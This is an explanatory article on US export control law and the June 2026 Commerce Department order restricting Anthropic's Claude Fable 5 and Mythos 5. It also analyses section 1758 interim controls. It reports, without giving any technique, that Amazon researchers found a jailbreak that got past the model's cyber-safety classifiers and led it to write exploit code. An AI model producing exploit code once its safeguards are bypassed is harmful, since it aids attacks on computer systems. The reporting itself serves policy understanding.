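# US export control authority over domestically developed AI models, and the deemed-export rule

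## What do US export controls cover?

Export controls are laws that require government approval before certain goods, software and technical knowledge can go to other countries, or to particular people and organisations. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian products and on "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military applications. It grants approval by issuing a licence. In June 2026 the department used these powers on AI models for the first time, when it ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

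*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) dates the modern US export control system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment and munitions. The controls expanded to civilian goods during the Second World War, and in 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, Congress passed a comprehensive set of peacetime controls. The main later statute, passed in 1979, last expired in 2001. Presidents then kept its regulations in force under a declared national emergency until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA, which has no expiry date, gives the government its power over dual-use exports, and BIS sets out the detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

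The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) begins with definitions and a statement of policy. The policy is to use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary to keep other countries from making military gains that would harm US security, to further US foreign policy significantly, or to meet international obligations. Section 4812 gives the President the power to control exports. Section 4813 requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and uses that threaten the country, to require licences, and to maintain a way to tell people they need one, either by changing the regulations or "individually by specific notice". Section 4817 adds a separate process, with its own conditions, for emerging and foundational technologies.

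### Items and the ways they move

The EAR apply to "items", which include commodities, software and technology. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes a commodity as any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Software is a collection of programs fixed in some tangible medium. Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. For example, a computer-controlled lathe is a commodity, the program that steers it is software, and the drawings a factory could use to build another lathe are technology. Technology does not have to be on paper, and a spoken explanation can also count.

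According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover almost everything inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made products that contain controlled US parts or derive from US technology. The main exclusions are items that another department exclusively controls, published information and software, and the results of fundamental research.

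Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person dealing with an item covered by the regulations may proceed without a licence unless a provision requires one. Most of the EAR consists of such provisions, and they apply to particular movements of an item, which section 4801 of the statute defines.

An **export** is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", including by email. The definition also includes the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to the recipient's own country. Source code is a program in the form programmers write, as distinct from object code, which is the version a machine executes.

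A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Like "export," the term also covers releases of technology or source code to a foreign person, in this case outside the United States. An **in-country transfer** is a change in the use or user of an item within a single foreign country.

If an Ohio company sells a measuring instrument to a laboratory in the Netherlands, the shipment is an export. If the laboratory later sells the instrument to a buyer in India, that is a reexport. If it instead passes the instrument to a weapons manufacturer in the Netherlands, that is an in-country transfer. US law can require a licence for each of these, including the two that take place outside the United States.

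US export controls can apply to a model that an American company builds and keeps in the United States. Under the statute, exports include sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague in a California office, as well as shipping goods abroad.

### Controls by list and controls by use

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* bases an exporter's obligations on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. A customer's other activities, such as financing or arranging freight for a weapons-proliferation project, can put that customer off limits. The exporter checks these facts against ten "general prohibitions". Two of these matter most for AI models, one based on a list of items and the other on uses and users.

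The Commerce Control List has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, such as computers (4), telecommunications and information security (5) and sensors (6). Each category has five groups, which are equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). An entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) begins with the category's digit and the group's letter, so ECCN 6A007 covers equipment in the sensors category. Its entry also gives the reasons for control, which are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism.

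The exporter next looks up the destination in the Country Chart. An X where the country's row meets the column for one of those reasons means the exporter needs a licence, unless a standing licence exception applies. The same instrument may therefore need a licence for one country but not for another. Exporters can classify their own products, but they are liable for mistakes. BIS must provide a classification to anyone who asks. Products subject to the EAR that match no entry on the list are classified as EAR99.

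The export control list has had a separate entry for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Biden administration added them through its AI Diffusion Rule, and that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office. But the text of part 734 that BIS displayed in August 2026 still contained a provision on foreign-made model weights "specified in ECCN 4E091". The provision's presence does not show that BIS enforces it.

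The other main reason an export may need a licence is its user or use, whether or not the item is on the list. General Prohibition Five forbids anyone to knowingly send any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 products, to a user or for a use that part 744 of the regulations prohibits, unless BIS has issued a licence. According to BIS, part 744 covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work, certain military and military-intelligence users, and the organisations on the Entity List, a register of parties whose activities BIS regards as contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Licence exceptions are mostly unavailable for these exports.

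Some of these sections also let BIS inform a company directly that it needs a licence. Exporters call this notice an "is-informed letter". If it arrives while goods are in transit, the company must stop until it has the licence.

A list entry must describe an item, usually by its technical properties, while an end-use control must describe a recipient or purpose and can cover ordinary items. To restrict a product that is not on the list, BIS needs either a connection to a prohibited user or use, or some other legal basis for a new control.

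### Who decides, and what a violation costs

ECRA gives its powers to the President but directs the Secretary of Commerce to exercise them in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the heads of other agencies. Those departments also take part in licensing. Companies apply to BIS, which charges no fee. The U.S. Code requires a licensing procedure in which other agencies participate and applicants are told why the government refused them. Congress added a nonbinding statement that decisions should generally come within 30 days. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, an interagency committee of assistant-secretary-level officials, decides by majority vote. Commerce chairs it, State, Defense and Energy have votes, and representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA are nonvoting members.

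Some of these departments run their own export regimes. Fergusson and colleagues explain that the State Department licenses munitions and the Treasury administers sanctions-based restrictions. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security handle criminal enforcement. The other regimes matter here mainly because BIS has no jurisdiction over items that the State Department exclusively controls as weapons.

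A person who wilfully violates ECRA, the EAR or an order under them commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Wilful attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties. In some cases a convicted violator also forfeits property connected with the offence, and any convicted violator can lose the right to export for up to ten years.

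Civil penalties do not require proof of wilfulness. Section 4819 sets the maximum for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the $300,000 to $374,474 as of August 2026, according to *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. That amount is unchanged from 2025. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies not to adjust their penalties because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data used in the inflation formula.

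For a large business, the limit of twice the transaction's value matters more, since it puts the maximum civil penalty on a $10 million contract at $20 million. The Secretary can also revoke a company's licences or prohibit it from exporting any controlled items, but must give notice and the opportunity for a hearing before imposing any civil penalty.

### What an AI model is made of

For export law, an AI model is at least three items: its weights, the code that runs them, and its outputs.

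The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored in files that can be copied, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export controls because they are themselves the technology at issue. BIS also classifies them as technology, under 4E091, where the E stands for technology; software would have a D. The EAR's definition of a deemed export covers technology and source code but excludes object code, so a foreign engineer's access to the weights inside the United States depends partly on which of these they are.

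The code is software in the ordinary sense. It loads the weights, turns a user's words into numbers, carries out the arithmetic and turns the result back into text. Sending its source code or object code abroad is an export. Inside the United States, showing a foreign person the source code is a deemed export, but handing over only the object code is not.

A model's answers are harder to classify because they can be about anything. An answer that corrects someone's grammar conveys no technology, but one that contains the information necessary to build or operate a controlled item might. Rozenshtein considers it arguable that output useful for cyberattacks falls within the definition of technology. On that view, whether an answer counts as technology depends on its content, and each answer would have to be judged separately.

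How a developer distributes a model determines which of these parts other people receive. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for download. Users can run and modify the model on their own machines, and they keep their copies whatever the developer or a government later decides. Because the EAR exclude published information and software, making the weights freely available to the public appears, on the face of the text, to take them outside BIS's jurisdiction.

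With hosted access, by contrast, the model stays on the provider's servers. The user types a request into a website or app, or a customer's program sends one through an application programming interface (API), a channel for software to communicate with software. The servers run the request through the weights and send back only the answer, so a user in Berlin can use a hosted model without receiving any of its weights or code. The provider can also refuse a request, filter an answer or close an account, but it loses these controls over anyone who has a copy of the weights.

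Export law developed around transfers of items, but customers with hosted access to an AI model can use it without receiving the model itself. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS does not consider providing cloud computing services to be an export. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. When Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version a month earlier, McCormick's office (2025) explained that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access to controlled technology".

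## What did the US government order in June 2026?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter on June 12, 2026, when Congress had still not passed the remote-access bill. The letter covered two hosted models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic shut both down for everyone the night the letter was sent. Lutnick loosened the order on June 26 and withdrew it on June 30. Journalists obtained all three letters, so there is little doubt about what he ordered. His reasons are harder to establish because most of the evidence is public posts by the two sides and remarks from anonymous sources.

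### Fable, Mythos and the months before June

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic built Fable 5 for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests and Fable 5's answers, and block material that could help someone attack a computer system. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for organisations that defend software and networks.

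Glasswing had already caused friction with the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the friction to April, when Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American companies to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals did. About 40 more US companies followed. The administration then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named as the company, said there was no basis for linking it to China.

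The White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over that episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had revoked the access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, some officials wanted an order before anyone reported a problem with Fable 5's safeguards.

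Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using the models in their Pentagon work. The government had never before applied that designation to an American business. Anthropic is challenging it in court.

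On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. S&P Global (2026) describes its main mechanism as a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also gave officials 60 days, until August, to develop a way of deciding which models the framework would cover, and that deadline had not passed when Anthropic released Fable 5. Administration officials nevertheless told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. Since the order created no duty to obtain approval, that complaint can only be about cooperation.

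Anthropic says it did cooperate with the government. It told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should block. Anthropic later said, in general terms, that the model had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

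Accounts differ on whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

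On Friday morning Bessent met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, cyber director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials to decide on a response. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

The two sides describe the next few hours differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not remove the model's safeguards generally. Bessent told him that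 he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Nolan (2026).

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm with an order that took effect immediately, and both models were offline by about 10 pm. Reports from that week place the 90-minute deadline earlier in the afternoon, when the government was still asking Anthropic to act voluntarily. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's, apply it to the letter instead.

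### What the letter of June 12 required

The longest published quotation from the letter is in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick told Amodei that "until further notice" Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" and expressly included deemed exports and deemed reexports. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

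According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. The regulations do not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so some news reports were slightly too narrow in saying that the order limited the models to US citizens.

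Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a person that a licence is required when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Whether either provision supports the order depends on conditions in the statute and the regulations.

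Reports conflict on whether Lutnick gave a reason. According to the Bloomberg story, he gave no basis for the restrictions. But a Reuters story, carried by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Both could be true if he named the risk in the regulation's own terms but gave no facts to support it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and it had to infer that the jailbreak was the cause.

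As written, the order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans in the United States. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and each foreign person it failed to exclude could have been a violation. It therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers and left its other models running.

### Why did the government act?

The administration's fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI and crypto czar. He wrote on X on June 13 that a "highly credible trusted partner of both Anthropic and the USG" had found the jailbreak. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly imposed export controls. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes him, and that Anthropic had "prioritized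 the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

Unnamed officials gave Axios a similar account. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and thought there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said the government had singled out Anthropic because other models on the market had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration before release.

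Anthropic responded on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, but it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In its view, the jailbreak technique was narrow and had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before release, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

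Anthropic conceded that narrow jailbreaks were inevitable and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It planned to make serious jailbreaks hard to produce, watch for them and shut them down quickly. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

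The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. In both, Amodei argued on Friday afternoon that the bypass was minor. Both models were still online when the letter arrived, hours after the government's deadline, so Anthropic did decline to withdraw them voluntarily. The accounts differ on whether it also refused to fix the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The 90-minute deadline left little time for a fix in any case. Anthropic announced one, a newly trained classifier, 18 days later.

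They also disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending software normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic on June 14. Their judgement carries some weight, but it does not establish what the NSA saw in the findings. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models has to be assessed separately.

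Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a second possible trigger, saying that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. This would fit the letter's legal ground, which concerned foreign military intelligence, better than a jailbreak does. But Albergotti relied on one unnamed person and could not identify the group or how it got access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion may have been about the Korean company, whose access began before Mythos 5 existed.

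Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a House committee a further explanation in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, and he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He attributed the order to "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, as the office that makes such assessments. Kessler's account and the reporting can both be true, since officials were already worried about Mythos before Jassy called, but his account does not explain why the order came a day after the call.

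Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial: the earlier dispute, Hegseth's remark, and the restriction of only one company.

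### The partial exemption of June 26

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Pressure then came from outside the talks. On June 18 members of the House wrote to Lutnick that the order raised "important questions for the broader U.S. AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), and on June 23 an Anthropic customer sued. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, helped lead the later negotiations, while Amodei stayed largely out of them. People familiar with the talks said this reduced the friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

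In his second letter, addressed to Brown, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Under the main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

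The June 12 order had never required a licence for these institutions' American staff in the United States. The exemption mattered because it removed the need to sort their employees by nationality, the problem that had led Anthropic to shut down the models.

The licence requirements for Fable 5 did not change. The other licence requirements would "remain in effect until further notice", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model with fewer safeguards but still required a licence for them to use the version with more safeguards. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

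On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, because the government had asked it to. No published export control letter required this restriction.

### The withdrawal of June 30

The third letter, also to Brown, ended the order. Lutnick wrote that, after BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports this wording from his post on X. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for exports, reexports or in-country transfers of "the Mythos or Fable models", including deemed exports and reexports.

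S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal. That fits the June 26 letter but not this one, which removed the licence requirement entirely for both models. The confusion may come from what happened to Mythos 5 afterwards. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 limited to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government on wider access for Glasswing members, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence to widen that access.

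Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on three commitments by Anthropic:

- to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models", in the words quoted by 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* from a Politico report;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models;
- to tell the government about malicious activity involving the models.

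Anthropic published its own, more detailed list the same day. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised to give the government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also rejected harmless programming requests more often.

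The published list does not show exactly what Anthropic committed to do, because, as Spencer Fane notes, the specific terms of the commitments in the letter remain undisclosed. Those terms matter because Commerce reserved the right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter does not set criteria for deciding whether either has happened, or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal before a new order. In his July testimony, Kessler extended the warning to other developers, saying that companies that did not follow the path in the June executive order now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

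## What must come before an interim control on an emerging technology?

Lutnick's letter of June 12 relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) requires that several departments take part in identifying a technology and that the public have a chance to comment. Commerce has not shown that it took these steps for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. If the law required them before an interim control, section 4817 could not support the order, although the letter's other legal ground, section 744.22 of the EAR, still might.

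Section 4817 of the U.S. Code is the same provision as section 1758 of the Act that Congress passed in 2018. BIS generally cites it as section 1758.

### How the government identifies a technology

The U.S. Code directs the President to set up and lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process". The Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part, along with the heads of other agencies as appropriate. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), BIS has the main role in practice because it already coordinates such work and publishes the resulting controls.

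A technology must be essential to US national security and must not already be a "critical technology" under five clauses of a separate law on foreign investment. According to Akin Gump, the second condition excludes technologies that the export control regulations already identify, or that agencies add to them under other powers.

The word "essential" limits the first test. During debate on the bill, some participants discussed using these controls for purely economic purposes, such as protecting domestic industries, but the final text allows only national security reasons. An administration still has broad authority to decide what counts as a national security concern, Akin Gump notes, and Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational".

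The agencies must use several kinds of information:

- public information;
- classified information, including intelligence from the Director of National Intelligence;
- information from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks;
- advice from BIS's advisory committees.

They must also consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. None of these factors automatically rules out a control, so a technology can qualify even if foreign companies are also working on it.

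Finally, the process must "include a notice and comment period". In US administrative practice, an agency publishes a proposal, anyone can respond in writing, and the agency considers the responses before it decides. Comments can supply facts that officials lack. Akin Gump advised companies to name a technology's foreign supplier and attach its specifications, rather than merely write that the technology was widely available overseas.

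### Can a letter come first?

Subsection (b)(1) requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish appropriate controls on technology identified in this way, by publishing regulations or through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That phrase describes an is-informed letter, so Congress expected Commerce to use such letters, but did not specify how early it could send one.

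On what can be called the identification-first reading, the process in subsection (a) must be complete before Commerce sends a letter. The argument has three premises:

1. Commerce can use subsection (b)(1) only on technology that the government has identified under subsection (a).
2. An interim control is one way of using subsection (b)(1), so the same limit applies to it.
3. The government has not identified a technology under subsection (a) until it has completed the whole process, including notice and comment.

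On this reading, "interim" means only that Commerce does not have to wait for a full regulation with technical definitions and changes to the control list.

The urgency reading lets Commerce send the letter before the process is complete. Its premises are:

1. Congress gave Commerce interim controls as well as regulations, so it must have wanted them to do something that regulations could not.
2. Their advantage is speed, which matters most when a danger will not wait.
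3. Commerce would lose that advantage if it had to publish a notice and consider comments first. The notice would also tell foreign governments what to acquire before the control began.

On this reading, Commerce can stop the exports immediately, and the agencies can finish identifying the technology while the control is in force.

The wording of subsection (b)(1) favours the first two premises of the identification-first reading. The subsection lists interim controls after the word "including", as an example of the controls that Commerce can place on identified technology, not as a separate power over technology that the agencies have yet to consider. It also presents a letter and "publishing additional regulations" as alternatives, which suggests that the letter replaces the regulation, not the identification.

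Another problem with the urgency reading is that section 4817 puts no time limit on an interim control. If a letter could come before identification, Commerce could leave it in force for years without ever asking for comments. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". A defender of the urgency reading would have to argue that the statute contains an unwritten deadline.

The third premise of the identification-first reading is weaker. The statute requires notice and comment for the interagency process but does not specify that comments must come before the agencies identify a particular technology or before Commerce controls it. The agencies must also consider classified information, which they could not put in a public notice.

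This allows a middle reading, in which the agencies must identify the technology before Commerce sends a letter, but the public can comment afterwards. Interim controls would then apply between the confidential decision and the published rule, which would give them a purpose without making the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" meaningless. This reading would also address most of the concern about delay, since four departments can confer much faster than the public can comment.

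### What was Congress trying to fix?

Section 1758 came out of a debate about foreign investment. According to Akin Gump, the original CFIUS reform bill would have let the committee review some American investments overseas, such as joint ventures in which a US technology company would share its intellectual property. The sponsors wanted the government to be able to block a deal that would release an important technology not yet covered by export controls.

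Over many hearings, a consensus formed that this plan was both too broad and too narrow. The committee would have had to review many harmless investments, yet a company could still have sold the same technology to the same foreign buyer without review if no investment was involved. Congress decided instead to use the export control system to identify such technologies and control them in every kind of transaction.

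Parts of this history support the urgency reading. The sponsors had wanted a power to stop individual deals, and Akin Gump saw the interim control as that power, moved from CFIUS to BIS. The firm gave the example of a foreign company that plans to use an unlisted American technology, obtained through a joint venture, against US security interests. BIS could block the transfer by letter "before regulations controlling such technologies are promulgated", without blacklisting the company or restricting the technology for everyone else. A public notice a month earlier could defeat the purpose of such a letter.

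Other parts of the debate support requiring identification first. Some proposals would have let CFIUS or a single department, such as Defense, nominate technologies for control. Congress required an interagency process so that the government would hear from all the relevant departments. If Commerce could act before that process began, it would have much the same single-department power that Congress chose not to create.

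Akin Gump's view of the order of events is unclear. The firm wrote that the government must offer notice and an opportunity to comment "before any new controls may be imposed", but also that BIS could use interim controls before it issued regulations. Both statements are true on the identification-first reading, and they are also compatible with the middle reading if "new controls" means permanent entries on the control list.

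Akin Gump published this analysis a month after ECRA became law. It is a lawyer's account of the debate, so it carries less weight than a statement by Congress would. Its example is also narrower than the June order. The firm thought the new power could "surgically address policy concerns" about specific technology in unusual circumstances, while Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

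### How BIS has used section 1758

BIS raised the possibility of controlling AI under this provision three months after ECRA passed. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) was an advance notice, which an agency publishes to collect views before it proposes a rule. It listed 14 broad categories of technology, including AI and machine learning, for which it gave 11 examples, such as neural networks, natural language processing, AI chips and "AI cloud technologies". BIS later extended the comment deadline from December 19, 2018, to January 10, 2019.

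Commerce could argue that this notice met the comment requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since both are neural networks that process language. But BIS said it would look within the listed categories for "specific emerging technologies". BIS was still asking what criteria to use, and it expected the process to lead to proposed rules for new entries on the control list. People who commented in 2018 also could not have discussed the hacking abilities of models that Anthropic would release in 2026.

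BIS also explained in the notice that, once the government has identified a technology under section 1758, the Act authorises Commerce to establish controls, "including interim controls". The order is the same on both the identification-first and the middle readings.

BIS asked for comments on foundational technologies in August 2020, but by May 2022 it had stopped trying to distinguish them from emerging ones. It explained why in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins. The toxins occur naturally, so they were not obviously "emerging", but new methods had made them easier to isolate and purify. BIS also noted that the same technology could improve existing products at one company and still be in development at another. Sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls, and ECRA did not require it. BIS therefore decided to call both groups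 "Section 1758 technologies".

The new name did not change the procedure. In the same proposal, BIS wrote that section 1758 requires the identification process to include notice and comment, and that it was therefore asking the public whether the toxins met the statutory criteria. The 2018 notice had listed biotechnology as well as AI, but BIS still sought comments on the toxins. This is strong evidence against treating that notice as sufficient for every later AI model.

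BIS also explained that a technology identified under section 1758 becomes a "critical technology" for CFIUS's reviews of foreign investment. Identifying a technology can therefore affect investors as well as exporters. If Commerce could do so in a private letter to one company, foreign investors in that company's competitors might not know that different rules applied to them.

The comment period on the toxins closed on June 22, 2022. BIS added the toxins to the control list in January 2023 through a Federal Register rule, *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). The Australia Group is a set of governments that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

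Almost seven months passed between the end of the comment period and the final rule. An interim letter could have covered much of that time, so the power would have some use even if Commerce always had to take comments first. But it would not help in an emergency. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Lutnick sent his letter.

BIS has sometimes imposed a section 1758 control before considering comments on it. In August 2022 it issued an interim final rule, *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), and asked for comments, but the rule took effect on the day of publication, according to a BIS announcement (2022). This is the best support in BIS's practice for the middle reading. But the rule implemented decisions made in 2021 by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on weapons and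 dual-use goods, so it is a weaker precedent for a control that one department devises by itself in a day.

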